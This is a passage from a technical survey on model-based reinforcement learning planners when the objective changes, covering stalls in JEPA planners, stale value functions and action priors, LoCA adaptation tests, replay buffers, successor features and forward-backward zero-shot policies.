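Lee and colleagues studied planners based on a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a model that predicts the representation of a future image instead of its pixels. As in PLDM, the planners minimize the distance between the predicted representation and the representation of a goal image.

In 12 of their 15 pushing settings, at least 96% of failures were stalls, in which the block didn't move. This happened with familiar shapes and clean images as well as altered ones. In the four settings they examined most closely, the model predicted that each short sequence of actions would reduce the cost by 0.030 to 0.095, but the actual reduction was zero.

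The block stayed in place partly because the model scored that outcome too favorably. The planner also started each search from its previous plan and improved it by gradient descent, so when the state hadn't changed, it returned almost the same plan. The cross-entropy method, which draws new samples, got the agent moving, but the block still stayed in place in 90% to 99% of failures.

In a maze task, stalls had a different cause. The model predicted the cost of staying in place almost exactly, but the agent was stuck at a local minimum, where none of the simple plans tested would lower the cost even with perfect predictions. An engineer can distinguish the two cases by comparing predicted and actual progress. If the model predicts progress that doesn't happen, it needs correcting. If it correctly predicts no progress, the engineer should change the cost function or lengthen the horizon.

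A planner can succeed even when its model ranks candidate plans badly. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, executed the candidate plans of two released models, without changing the models or the physics. In a simple maze, with a small search, the final candidates included a successful plan in 90.3% of episodes, but the top-scoring plan succeeded in only 56.2%. With replanning, the same planner succeeded in 89.6% of episodes, so its success rate hid most of these mistakes.

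They also scored each candidate by the image it actually led to, which removes the model's prediction error. In the maze, this eliminated most of the ranking error, so most of that error came from the predictions. On the block-pushing task, using the true images helped little, so the distance was a poor measure of success. The same test works for a new cost function. If the function ranks plans badly even on their true outcomes, a better dynamics model won't help.

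A larger search can improve results. On the pushing task, increasing the number of candidates per plan from 320 to 9,000 raised the success rate of a single plan from 12.5% to 67.4%. In these tests, the larger search found good plans more often, but its top-scoring final candidate did about as well as a final candidate chosen at random.

How well a model ranks candidate plans can also depend on how the plans were generated. *CriticJEPA* (2026) reports that a frozen predictor could distinguish between plans proposed by a goal-conditioned policy even where its ranking of plans from gradient search was uninformative. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) reports that training a model to rank candidates better in latent space does not necessarily improve their ranking by physical distance to the goal. Engineers should therefore test the model's rankings on plans from their own planner, using the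 physical quantity they care about.

### Correcting the model during use

Several recent methods update the model while it is in use. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) takes one gradient step after each executed group of actions to reduce the error on recent predictions. In tests by Lee and colleagues, it raised success with the T-shaped block from 53.3% to 84.7%. Lee and colleagues' own method reached 78.7% without changing any weights during use. They first fine-tuned the model on the planner's runs, then had the planner store each prediction error and use it to correct later predictions for similar states and actions.

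Updates like these could supply missing data after the objective changes, but they are unlikely to restore a lost variable. With the red block, AdaJEPA's success rate was 8.7%, no better than the rate without AdaJEPA.

More accurate predictions also don't guarantee better plans, because the model learns only from actions that the planner tried. It can remain wrong about the untried action that would reach the goal. Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, address this with OpTTA, which minimizes

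$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \alpha L_{\text{plan}}$$

The update minimizes both the prediction error on observed transitions and the predicted cost of the candidate plans. Minimizing the predicted cost makes the model's predictions more optimistic about reaching the goal. Updating only the predictor raised success by 13.5 percentage points on average, compared with 6.9 for AdaJEPA, but both methods lowered success on a two-room navigation task with altered images. Optimistic predictions also encourage actions whose results are uncertain, which is risky if the new objective is a safety limit.

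None of these studies gave the planner a new kind of task. Lee and colleagues and Zhang and Li also tried other ways of scoring plans, but only to reach the same goals more often. The table gives each study's standard score:

| Study | What changed at test time | How the planner scored plans |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Li | Nothing | Distance to a goal image |
| Lee and colleagues | Nothing in some tests; block shape, image appearance, maze physics or layout in others | Distance to a goal image |
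| Wang and colleagues, AdaJEPA | The same kinds of change | Distance to a goal image |
| Zhang and colleagues, JEPA-TTT | Dynamics only | Frozen reward model |
| Mete and colleagues, OpTTA | Nothing in some tests; image appearance, block shape, mass or damping in others | Distance to a goal image |

In JEPA-TTT, Zhang and colleagues show examples where the frozen model ranked a worse plan above a better one after the dynamics changed. Updating the predictor corrected the ranking, and it cut prediction error by 83% on average across all tests. They state that the method is not designed for reward changes. These studies show how learned models mislead planners, but they don't measure how often a new objective would cause the same failures. Anand and colleagues' experiment with unseen rewards is more direct evidence, though from an older system.

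### Penalizing uncertainty and staying near the data

MOPP discards plans on which its ensemble of models disagrees too much. A milder version of this defence keeps those plans but subtracts a penalty from their reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here u measures the disagreement and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a familiar plan has a predicted return of 10 and a total disagreement of 0.5, while an unfamiliar plan has a predicted return of 14 and a total disagreement of 3. With λ = 1, the unfamiliar plan scores higher (11 versus 9.5), but with λ = 2 it scores lower (8 versus 9). An engineer who changes the scale of the reward therefore has to choose λ again.

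The penalty limits which new objectives the planner can pursue. If an objective requires states outside the data, a large λ rules out the plans that would achieve it, and the planner may do almost nothing. A small λ allows those plans but gives little protection against model errors.

Disagreement also misses errors that all the models share. If they all use a latent state that lacks the battery charge, their predictions can agree closely and still be useless for a cost function that depends on charge. Lambert and colleagues found that objective mismatch persisted with ensembles, with reward and validation accuracy peaking at very different points in training. Mete and colleagues note that reliable uncertainty estimates are hard to obtain when test conditions differ from those in training.

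The other defence is to search mainly among actions like those in the data, using an action prior. In MuZero, the bonus for exploring an action is proportional to the probability that the prior gives it, so an action with a probability of 1% initially gets one-fiftieth of the bonus of an action with 50%. He and colleagues found that this steers the search towards actions where the model is more accurate. As with other priors, the drawback is that the search rarely explores unusual actions that a new objective may need.

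*Skill-JEPA* (2026) restricts the search in a less task-specific way, by learning short action sequences, called skills, from the recordings and planning over those. Planning over individual actions reached 87% of goals 20 steps away but only 42% of goals 80 steps away. In one test with more distant goals, planning over skills raised success from 0.4% to 38%. Such a planner can combine recorded movements in new orders, but an objective that needs a movement absent from the recordings still requires new data.

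## When the learned value function still encodes the old objective

A planner can keep pursuing the old objective through its terminal value V, even with an accurate dynamics model and a well-chosen new cost. If the planner learned V under the old rewards, V still gives credit to plans that end near those rewards.

### The largest possible loss

Assume that the dynamics model is perfect, that the search always finds the best plan, and that V is never off by more than ε from the true optimal value. In terms of rewards, the planner maximizes

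$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r(x_k,u_k)+\gamma^H V(x_H)$$

An action's score is the score of the best plan that starts with it. If V were exact, that score would equal the action's true value. The error in V enters only at the end of the plan, where the discount multiplies it by γ^H, so each action's score is off by at most γ^H ε. In the worst case, the planner underrates the best action by that amount and overrates another by the same amount, so choosing the wrong one costs at most 2γ^H ε. It can make such a mistake at every later step too, with each one discounted by a further factor of γ:

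$$\text{loss} \le 2\gamma^H\varepsilon\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = \frac{2\gamma^H\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose V was exact before the reward for each step changed by up to δ. These changes add up over all future steps, so ε can reach δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, which is δ/(1−γ). The limit on the loss becomes 2γ^H δ/(1−γ)².

With γ = 0.99, this limit equals 20,000 × 0.99^H × δ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100 in total, so the limit is informative only when it is below 100. At a horizon of 32 steps, which Zhou and colleagues used for D-MPC, it is still about 145 when the rewards have changed by only 1% of their range. It drops below 100 at 69 steps for a 1% change, and at 528 steps if the rewards can change by their full range.

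These are worst cases, so a planner with a short horizon may still do well. Adding 1 to the reward at every step of an endless task makes the old V wrong by 100 everywhere, but the planner's choices stay the same because every plan gains equally. Errors in V cause harm only when they differ between the states where plans can end.

*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) introduces LOOP, a planner that uses a learned model and a learned value function, and analyzes how errors in the model, the value function and the search affect it. Compared with looking one step ahead, looking H steps ahead reduces the effect of value error by a factor of at least γ^(H−1) but adds a term for model error. A longer horizon therefore helps when the value function is less accurate than the model. Changing the reward makes the value function less accurate but doesn't affect the dynamics model, so the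 best horizon is probably longer than the original one.

### A corridor with two exits

A planner that uses new rewards with a stale value function can do worse than one that was not updated at all, as a small example shows. A corridor has an exit at each end, T1 and T2, 20 steps apart. The agent moves left or right one step at a time and earns a reward only when it leaves. T1 used to pay 4 and now pays 1, while T2 still pays 2. The discount factor is 0.9, and the planner looks 3 steps ahead. It uses the new rewards, but its terminal value is the exact optimal value under the old ones. In most of the corridor, a position d steps from T1 therefore has a terminal value of 4 × 0.9^(d−1).

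From the middle, leaving through T2 is worth 0.77 and leaving through T1 is worth 0.39. Neither exit is within 3 steps, so only the terminal value affects the choice. Three steps towards T1 score 1.55 and three towards T2 score 0.82, so the planner heads for T1.

One step from T1, the planner can enter and collect 1, or it can step back and forth and end its plan two steps from the exit, where V is 3.6. The second plan scores 0.9³ × 3.6 = 2.62, so the planner doesn't enter. It makes a similar comparison after every move and stays within four steps of T1 forever, earning nothing. Replanning doesn't help because the reward of 4 always appears to lie just beyond the horizon. A policy trained on the old rewards would at least have exited through T1 and collected 1.

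A longer horizon eventually fixes this. The table gives scores from the middle of the corridor:

| Horizon | Best plan that hovers near T1 | Plan that leaves through T2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.55 | Out of reach |
| 10 | 1.26 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

T2 is only 10 steps away, but leaving through it doesn't become the best plan until the horizon reaches 16, because shorter horizons don't discount the outdated value of 4 enough.

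The example also shows how loose the limit on the loss is. V is off by at most 3, so the formula allows a loss of 43.7 at a horizon of 3, but the largest actual loss is about 1.06. It occurs 13 steps from T1, where the planner still heads for T1 instead of leaving through T2.

### Learning agents that face the same change

The corridor is a simplified version of the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) adapted that test from neuroscience experiments that distinguish planning from habit in people and rodents. In both the corridor and the LoCA test, the reward at T1 drops from 4 to 1 and the reward at T2 is 2. A one-way boundary surrounds T1, so an agent that crosses it can leave only by ending the episode.

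The agent first trains on the old rewards from starting points everywhere. Then T1's reward drops, and the agent trains only from starting points inside the zone. It can observe the new reward there but gets no new experience of anywhere else. To do well from other starting points, it has to combine the new reward with what it learned earlier about the rest of the environment. In the original test, a final phase lets the agent train everywhere again. The LoCA regret, which is zero for an ideal planner, counts the training steps the agent loses to failure in that phase.

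Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the scoring in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They call an agent adaptive if it earns a nearly optimal return both before the change and after training only in the zone.

LoCA is harder than being given a new cost function by an operator, because in LoCA the agent gets no signal that the reward has changed and must learn the new reward from local samples. An agent that fails LoCA might therefore cope well with an edited cost function, depending on why it failed.

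Wan and colleagues began with three agents that store a separate value for every cell of a small grid. All three learned the original task about equally fast, but only one adapted:

- The agent that adapted had a model that predicts one step ahead. After each move, it recomputed the value of a randomly chosen cell, so the new reward spread through the whole grid.
- Another agent had the same kind of model but recomputed only the value of the cell it was in. During training in the zone, the values everywhere else stayed stale.
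- The remaining agent updated random cells, but its model predicted two steps ahead from the current cell and one action. Since the second action wasn't an input, the predictions assumed whatever the old policy usually did next, which in most of the grid was to move towards T1.

The two agents that failed mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing, like the planner in the corridor. Sarsa(λ), which learns action values without a model, earned more than either because it kept going to T1 and collecting a reward of 1.

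Van Seijen and colleagues had already found that a multi-step model can help an agent learn its original task but make it far worse at adapting to a new reward. When the agent learned a single task from scratch, predicting five steps ahead instead of one reduced regret from about 43,000 training steps to 34,500. After the reward changed, predicting five steps ahead raised regret from 1,680 to 34,770.

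### MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2

Van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. T1 was reaching the hilltop and T2 was coming almost to rest in the valley. MuZero's best regret was 2,240 steps, lower than Sarsa(λ)'s 7,300 but still well above zero. Doubling the number of simulated searches per move made little difference.

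Wan and colleagues attribute part of this to stale values. MuZero trains on a replay buffer, a store of past experience, and saves a target value with each entry when it collects the data but doesn't recompute it later. During training in the zone, the targets for all other states still reflect the old reward, so replaying that experience teaches the network the old values again.

Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn models from camera images, on a simulated two-jointed arm with two targets. PlaNet plans with the cross-entropy method and has no value function, while DreamerV2 uses its model to train a policy and a value function. Neither adapted. A stale value function can't explain PlaNet's failure, so there must be at least one other cause.

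The fault was in the agents' learned reward models. When the agents kept the old replay buffer, most of its data for T1 still carried the old reward, so they predicted too high a reward there. In another version, the researchers cleared the buffer when the reward changed and refilled it with data from random movement. The agents then predicted the reward for T1 correctly, but their networks forgot the rewards outside the zone, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

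Wan and colleagues count four failure modes across these experiments. Only some of them should remain when an operator supplies the new cost as a formula:

| What goes wrong | Where it appeared | With a new cost supplied as a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Value updates reach only the states the agent visits | Agent that updates its current cell; probably MuZero | Remains until something recomputes the other values |
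| The model's predictions assume the old policy | Agent with the two-step model | Remains |
| Old data in a large buffer interferes with new data | PlaNet and DreamerV2 | Disappears for rewards, since the formula replaces the reward model |
| The network forgets areas missing from a small buffer | PlaNet and DreamerV2 | Disappears for rewards, but can still damage a dynamics model that keeps training |

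### Dropping the value and looking further ahead

The simplest fix is to set V to zero. In the corridor, the planner then needs a horizon of 10 instead of 16 to find T2 from the middle. With a horizon shorter than 10, every plan from the middle scores zero, so the scores give no basis for choosing a direction.

Sparse rewards make this a serious limitation. PlaNet couldn't learn the Mountain Car task even before the reward changed. Van Seijen and colleagues think this is probably because reaching an exit takes 80 to 120 steps, compared with 10 to 15 in the sparse-reward tasks where PlaNet had worked. A cost that varies at every step, such as energy use or distance from a goal, is easier to plan for without V because even short plans get different scores.

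Looking further ahead also takes more computation and gives prediction errors more time to build up. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018), which introduced the planner POLO, describes how planning can compensate for errors in an approximate value function, and how the value function can shorten the planning horizon and help the planner escape local optima. POLO planned with a physics simulator, so a longer horizon didn't expose it to the errors of a learned model.

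Without V, the score does not penalize a plan that ends just before a fall, as may have happened with the crouching walker. A penalty for dangerous states can help, and so can a terminal set, which restricts where a plan may end.

Liu and colleagues tested planning without a terminal value on a sequence of six robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door and pressing a button. At each switch, the planners received the new reward function, much as they would if an operator changed the objective. All the planners used the cross-entropy method but learned their dynamics models differently. The researchers also tested soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns a policy and a value function without a dynamics model.

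| Agent | Average success on all six tasks at the end | Average shortfall from perfect success while learning |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, trained only on the current task | 0.7% | 67.7% |
| SAC, trained on all data so far | 41.5% | 77.6% |
| Planner with a deep model, trained only on the current task | 24.9% | 37.7% |
| Planner with a deep model, trained on all data so far | 73.1% | 31.0% |
| Planner with Liu and colleagues' online model | 72.9% | 27.6% |

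The planners failed much less than SAC while learning new tasks. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stale values, because SAC also lacks a dynamics model. None of the planners had a terminal value that could go stale.

The results also show that the dynamics model can forget earlier tasks even when the agent is given the reward. The deep model trained only on the current task lost much of its ability to support the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues' online model avoids this with a wide, shallow network whose first layer stays fixed. Each observation activates only a few of the network's features, and the agent solves directly for their output weights. It keeps running totals that summarize all past data, so new observations add to the earlier evidence and the agent doesn't need to store and replay every example.

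### Recomputing the value inside the model

An engineer can keep V and apply Bellman updates to it, using the dynamics model, the new reward and the best action in each state. Each sweep, which updates every state once, multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ.

With an exact model, one sweep has the same effect on the planner's choices as adding one step to the horizon. In the corridor, the 3-step planner can therefore choose T2 from the middle after 13 sweeps, just as it can with a horizon of 16. Starting from zero instead of the old values takes only 7 sweeps. The old values fall slowly because neighbouring positions near T1 keep each other's values high, since the agent could move from one to the other. Starting again can therefore be faster than correcting the old value function after a large fall in a reward, but the old values are probably a better starting point after a small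 change.

A robot with continuous states can't update every state, so it matters which ones it updates. Dyna is a family of methods that train a value function on the model's predictions. Wan and colleagues found that an existing linear version failed LoCA on Mountain Car because it planned from artificial feature vectors that didn't correspond to real states. When they instead sampled features from states the car had visited, the method adapted and earned a nearly optimal return.

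That version needed a large store of visited states. With a small one, states from the zone soon filled the store, and planning stopped updating the values elsewhere. A neural-network version failed even with its best settings, again because of forgetting or interference in the learned model.

Recomputing V needs no new data if the model is accurate and the new reward is a formula over the model's predicted states. It takes training time, however, and the model's errors now affect the value function as well as the plans. During training, the planner could run without V and use a longer horizon, if the machine can operate with slower decisions.

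Another option is to train a value function that takes a description of the task as an extra input. The planner can then use it for a new goal without retraining, as long as the goal resembles those in training. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold leave this extension of MBOP to future work. Successor features offer a related shortcut when the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

### Removing only the outdated experience

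If the new reward is a formula, the engineer can recompute the reward for every stored transition and keep the whole replay buffer. The engineer can't do this when the planner has to learn the reward from new scores, which may cover only part of the state space. The agent then needs to discard outdated rewards without forgetting everything else.

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) does this with a buffer called LoFo. An ordinary buffer discards its oldest entry when full. LoFo finds the stored states close to the new one and discards the oldest of them if that neighbourhood is full. It measures closeness with a network trained to place states near each other when the agent can move between them in one step.

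In the LoCA test, the LoFo buffer gradually replaces the old rewards near T1 while keeping the data about the rest of the environment. PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural version of Dyna all adapted when they used it. DreamerV2 correctly predicted a reward of about 1 for T1 with LoFo, but predicted about 2.5 with a large ordinary buffer. With a small ordinary buffer, it also predicted about 1 for T1, but its predictions for T2 became inaccurate. For PlaNet and DreamerV2, the researchers deleted only the outdated reward labels and kept the recorded movements, which were still valid for training the dynamics model.

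LoFo also needed far less storage. On Mountain Car, it held about 30,000 samples, while the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million and still failed. But the tests changed only the reward, and the environments were easy to explore. Reaching a target in the arm task takes about 25 actions, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues caution that longer tasks may also require better planning.

In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) divide the model instead. Their agent groups states by reward and gives each group its own model, or its own output layer for predicting rewards. When it detects an unfamiliar reward, it clears the old data for the affected group and retrains only that part of the model. The other reward predictions stay fixed, so the agent can't forget them.

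These agents adapted faster than agents with LoFo, including in versions with noisy rewards and a zone that became slippery. Using three complete models took three times the memory and running time of an ordinary agent, but using separate output layers added almost no memory or running time. The grouping suits LoCA because the environment has three clear reward levels. It is less obvious how to divide a smoothly varying penalty, such as one for energy use.

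### Stale action priors

An action prior can also preserve the old objective, and lengthening the horizon doesn't remove that influence. Discounting reduces the weight of V as plans get longer, but the prior affects every action in every candidate plan. If the new objective requires a long run of actions that the prior makes unlikely, extending the plan can make a suitable candidate harder to find.

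Suppose the old prior always proposes an action of 0.4, the new goal requires negative actions, and the planner adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. Each action then has about a 16% chance of being negative. Only about 0.6 of every 1,000 candidates will have four negative actions in a row, so the planner will often have no suitable plan to score. Doubling the noise raises the expected number to about 9 per 1,000, but also makes the other candidates more erratic.

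MBOP's four-legged robot seems to have had this problem. It kept drifting forwards after Argenson and Dulac-Arnold replaced its reward with one for a different direction. They may have strengthened this bias by excluding episodes with low returns on the original task of walking forwards from the training data for this robot's prior. Excluding those episodes improved performance on the original task only slightly, so an engineer who expects the objective to change might do better to train the prior on all the episodes.

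MuZero's results also suggest that adding more noise to the prior can help. Van Seijen and colleagues varied the proportion of random noise mixed into the prior at the start of each search. With one version of the model, raising the proportion from 10% to 20% cut the LoCA regret from 5,930 to 2,240. At 40% the regret was 4,350, and at 60% or more MuZero no longer learned the correct policy. The increase from 10% to 20% also helped when MuZero learned the task from scratch, though proportionally less, so some of the benefit probably came from better exploration in general.

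When there is too little data to plan without the prior, an engineer could draw some candidates from the prior and others from a much wider distribution. The planner can then use familiar actions where they still work and find alternatives where they don't. A more thorough fix is to score the recorded episodes with the new cost function and retrain the prior on the best ones, but this works only if the episodes contain some of the required behaviour.

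## Policies that accept a new reward without training

A stored value becomes outdated when the rewards change because it is a sum of the old rewards. A policy can instead learn to predict what it will encounter and apply the rewards to that prediction later. Some trained policies use this approach to take a new reward as an input. These zero-shot policies need no further training for the new task and don't search over plans.

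### Successor features

The simplest version needs a reward that is a weighted sum of features, which are measurements of a single step, such as distance moved or energy used. If φ is the list of features and w the list of weights, the reward is r = φ·w. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, define a policy's successor features as the discounted sum of the features that it can expect to encounter:

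$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\left[\,\phi_{t+1} + \gamma\,\phi_{t+2} + \gamma^2\phi_{t+3} + \dots \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

The weights are the same at every step, so they factor out of the sum, and the policy's Q-value is

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w$$

Successor features, ψ, extend Dayan's 1993 successor representation, which records how often a policy will visit each state, with later visits discounted. A network can learn ψ by the same methods as an ordinary value function, because ψ satisfies a Bellman equation with features in place of rewards. When the objective changes, the engineer needs only the new reward weights, w, which can come directly from a formula or from a regression on scored examples.

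Multiplying ψ by the new w gives the value of the old policy under the new reward. It doesn't give a better policy, so Barreto and colleagues store several policies and choose among them.

### Choosing among stored policies

Suppose a patrol robot has two stored policies and two features, one that counts time in the warehouse and one that counts time in the yard. From the robot's current position, policy A has ψ = (8, 1) and policy B has ψ = (2, 6).

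| New weights | Value of policy A | Value of policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0): be in the warehouse | 8 | 2 | A |
| (0.2, 1): mostly be in the yard | 2.6 | 6.4 | B |
| (−1, 0): stay out of the warehouse | −8 | −2 | B, but never entering would score 0 |

Both policies are poor for the last objective because neither of them avoids the warehouse.

Generalized policy improvement makes this comparison again at every step. In each state, it takes the action with the highest value under any of the n stored policies:

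$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \max_{i=1,\dots,n} \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w$$

Barreto and colleagues prove that, from every state, the resulting policy is at least as good as the best stored policy. If the stored Q-values are off by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1−γ). *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) describes the two steps, scoring every stored policy and then combining them, as a quick way to construct a solution to a new task.

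The combination can do better than every stored policy. If one policy collects red objects and another collects blue ones, a robot with positive weights on both can collect the red objects first. Once they are gone, the red policy's value falls to zero and the robot switches to the blue policy. In the warehouse example, the guaranteed value is only −2, but the robot might do better. If it is outside the gate, waiting one more step postpones the penalty, so it may keep waiting.

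In the corridor with two exits, suppose one feature records an exit through T1 and the other an exit through T2. From the middle, ψ is (0.39, 0) for a policy that heads for T1 and (0, 0.39) for one that heads for T2. Under the old weights, (4, 2), these policies have values of 1.55 and 0.77, so the agent heads for T1. Under the new weights, (1, 2), the values are 0.39 and 0.77, so it immediately heads for T2. The planner with a stale value function hovered near T1 instead. A planner could also use the highest ψ·w at the end of each plan as its terminal value, which would then change with the weights.

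Barreto and colleagues also limit the loss compared with a policy that is optimal for the new reward. If the stored policies are optimal for weights w_1 to w_n, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\,\min_j \lVert w - w_j\rVert + \varepsilon\right)$$

where φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector. If all the weight vectors have length 1, no policy can lose more than 2φ_max/(1−γ) anyway. The limit is therefore informative only when the new weights lie within 60 degrees of a stored set, even with no error in ψ. If policies A and B were optimal for (1, 0) and (0, 1), the weights (−1, 0) would be at least 90 degrees from both.

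In one experiment, an agent moved through four rooms, collecting some objects and avoiding others. The rewards for three classes of object changed every 20,000 steps, for a total of 250 tasks. The agent with successor features earned more than twice the average return of a method that reuses old policies, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. But the agent kept learning during each task, so this was faster learning rather than purely zero-shot performance.

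Another experiment came closer to changing the objective without training. A simulated arm trained on 4 target positions also got better at reaching 8 others. However, the features were the negative distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had to know the other 8 before training began.

### Learning the features as well

Forward-backward (FB) representations avoid choosing features by hand. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) starts from M^π(s,a,s'), the discounted number of future visits to state s' that policy π will make after taking action a in state s. The policy's Q-value is the sum, over all states s', of M^π(s,a,s') times the reward at s'.

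A complete table of M would be enormous, and every policy would need its own. Touati and Ollivier instead train two networks, F and B, whose outputs are vectors of the same length d:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

Here ρ(s') is how often s' occurs in the training data, and z is a vector that selects one policy from a family. F describes where that policy will go from the current state, and B describes how to reach a given state. Multiplying both sides by the reward and adding over s' gives

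$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)\cdot z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\left[\,r(s)\,B(s)\,\right]$$

The policy for a vector z takes the action that maximizes F(s,a,z)·z. If z equals z_r, the policy therefore maximizes its own Q-value under the reward r in every state, which makes it optimal.

Training needs recorded movements but no rewards. At each step, the algorithm draws a random z and uses a Bellman equation for future visits to improve F and B. For continuous actions, a further network learns to output the best action directly. At deployment, the operator computes z in one of these ways:

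- For a reward formula, score a sample of recorded states, multiply each score by B(s) and average.
- For a reward with no formula, do the same with states that someone has scored.
- For a target state g, set z = B(g).

The proof of optimality assumes perfect training. Touati and Ollivier show that if F·B is off by ε on average, the loss is at most 3ε/(1−γ) times the largest reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is 300ε. The largest possible loss is 100, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/3, or about 0.33% of the average value that F·B has to predict, which is also 100.

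### How close they come to retraining

In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) made the comparison with retraining that the replanning studies left out. They tested FB and ten versions of successor features, each with a different way of learning φ, on 13 simulated tasks. The tasks included reaching goals in a maze and making a two-legged walker stand, run and flip. For each task, they also trained a policy with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning method, on the same recordings with that task's rewards.

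FB reached 81% of TD3's score on average across three sets of recordings, and 85% on its best set. The best successor features reached 74% and came from the graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes which states are easily reachable from which others. The other kinds of features worked on some tasks and failed on others.

An operator who used FB for these tasks would therefore score about a fifth lower, on average, than with a retrained policy, but would avoid the retraining. Each method received the goal directly in the maze and learned every other task from 10,000 scored states. Scoring that many states takes little effort with a formula, but a lot when people have to judge each one.

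Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, question whether FB training reliably converges. F predicts the future visits of a policy that is defined by F, so the target moves whenever F improves. Their alternative, one-step FB, predicts the future visits of the fixed policy that collected the data, then takes a single improvement step for the new reward. In small test problems, its error was about 100,000 times smaller than FB's. Over ten simulated domains, it improved zero-shot performance by 24% on average.

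Standard FB is designed to find the optimal policy for each reward. The new method takes a single improvement step, which is more stable but may stop well short of the optimal policy when the recorded behaviour was poor. Zheng and colleagues report that the resulting policy is an efficient starting point for further training, which would help in such cases.

### Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero

Meta Motivo applies FB to the whole body of a simulated humanoid. Its training method, FB-CPR, adds a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the policy's movements from recorded human ones. The policy gets a higher reward when the discriminator can't distinguish them, which keeps its behaviour human-like. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) describes how Motivo tracks motions, reaches poses and optimizes combinations of rewards without training for each task.

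In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to a real robot, the Unitree G1, which has 29 controllable joints. They trained the policy in simulation, with about 2.4 hours of human motion as a reference. The policy's task vector z has 256 numbers. Given simple reward formulas, the real robot walked at commanded speeds, sat, crouched and raised its arms. Adding two rewards together made it walk backwards with its arms raised.

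Li and colleagues measured performance on 24 rewards in simulation. Each reward lies between 0 and 1 per step and each episode has 500 steps, so the maximum score is 500, though a robot starting from a standing pose can't always reach it. The policy for the real robot scored 221.9 on average. An idealized version, which received the full simulated state and trained without random variations in the physics, scored 299.3. The gap of 26% was much larger than for reaching poses (11%) or tracking motions (2%). They attribute the gap partly to sparse rewards, which magnify any error in the model.

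They did not train a separate policy for each reward, so these scores don't show how much better such a policy would do. On the real robot, they measured only motion tracking and presented the reward results as demonstrations.

Computing z was itself a source of error. Li and colleagues averaged over a random sample of 400,000 states, and different samples gave different policies. For one reward, a few of those policies performed very badly. States from the human recordings gave better results for common movements such as walking forwards, while states the policy visited during training worked better for crouching and turning. An engineer could reduce the risk by computing z from several samples, testing each resulting policy in simulation and keeping the best.

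A longer z can represent more rewards but is harder to choose well. In a separate test, the average reward score rose from 213.8 when z had 32 numbers to 307.4 with 512, then fell to 252.4 with 1,024. When the researchers searched for z with the cross-entropy method on selected tasks, the largest model did as well as or better than smaller ones. It had learned the required behaviour, but the averaging formula had not chosen a z that produced it.

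### Rewards outside the learned features

Successor features give the optimal policy only for rewards that are weighted sums of the d features in φ, and some rewards may not fit this form even when φ describes the state completely. In the maze, an agent's coordinates x and y specify its position exactly. But a weighted sum of x and y can only reward going further in some direction, so these features could not be used to reach a goal in the middle, as Touati and colleagues found.

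Better features can express far more with the same number of dimensions. On a circular track with n positions, two features, the sine and cosine of the agent's angle, are enough to reach any position optimally, whereas using one feature per position would require n features.

FB has a similar limit. Suppose two neighbouring positions are equally common in the data and B gives them the same vector. Rewards of 1 at one and −1 at the other then average to zero, so the policy receives no information about the reward. Touati and Ollivier expect FB to preserve long-range differences in reward but blur local ones. In a small maze with d = 25, the agent often stopped right next to its goal. A tight limit on torso height would probably be blurred in the same way.

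Zheng and colleagues show that an exact FB representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions, which is infinitely many for a robot with continuous joint angles. With fewer dimensions, there are always some rewards for which the predicted values are arbitrarily wrong, but the benchmark results suggest that many of the rewards people want are not among them.

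Designers who know roughly which rewards later users will specify can make a policy more likely to handle them well. For the game Ms. Pacman, Touati and Ollivier trained B on position alone, while F still received the whole screen. The policy could then accept any reward that depended only on position, including nonlinear ones, but no others. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) shows how to train the features for the best average performance over an assumed range of future tasks. However, some assumptions about those tasks lead to unexpectedly narrow features.

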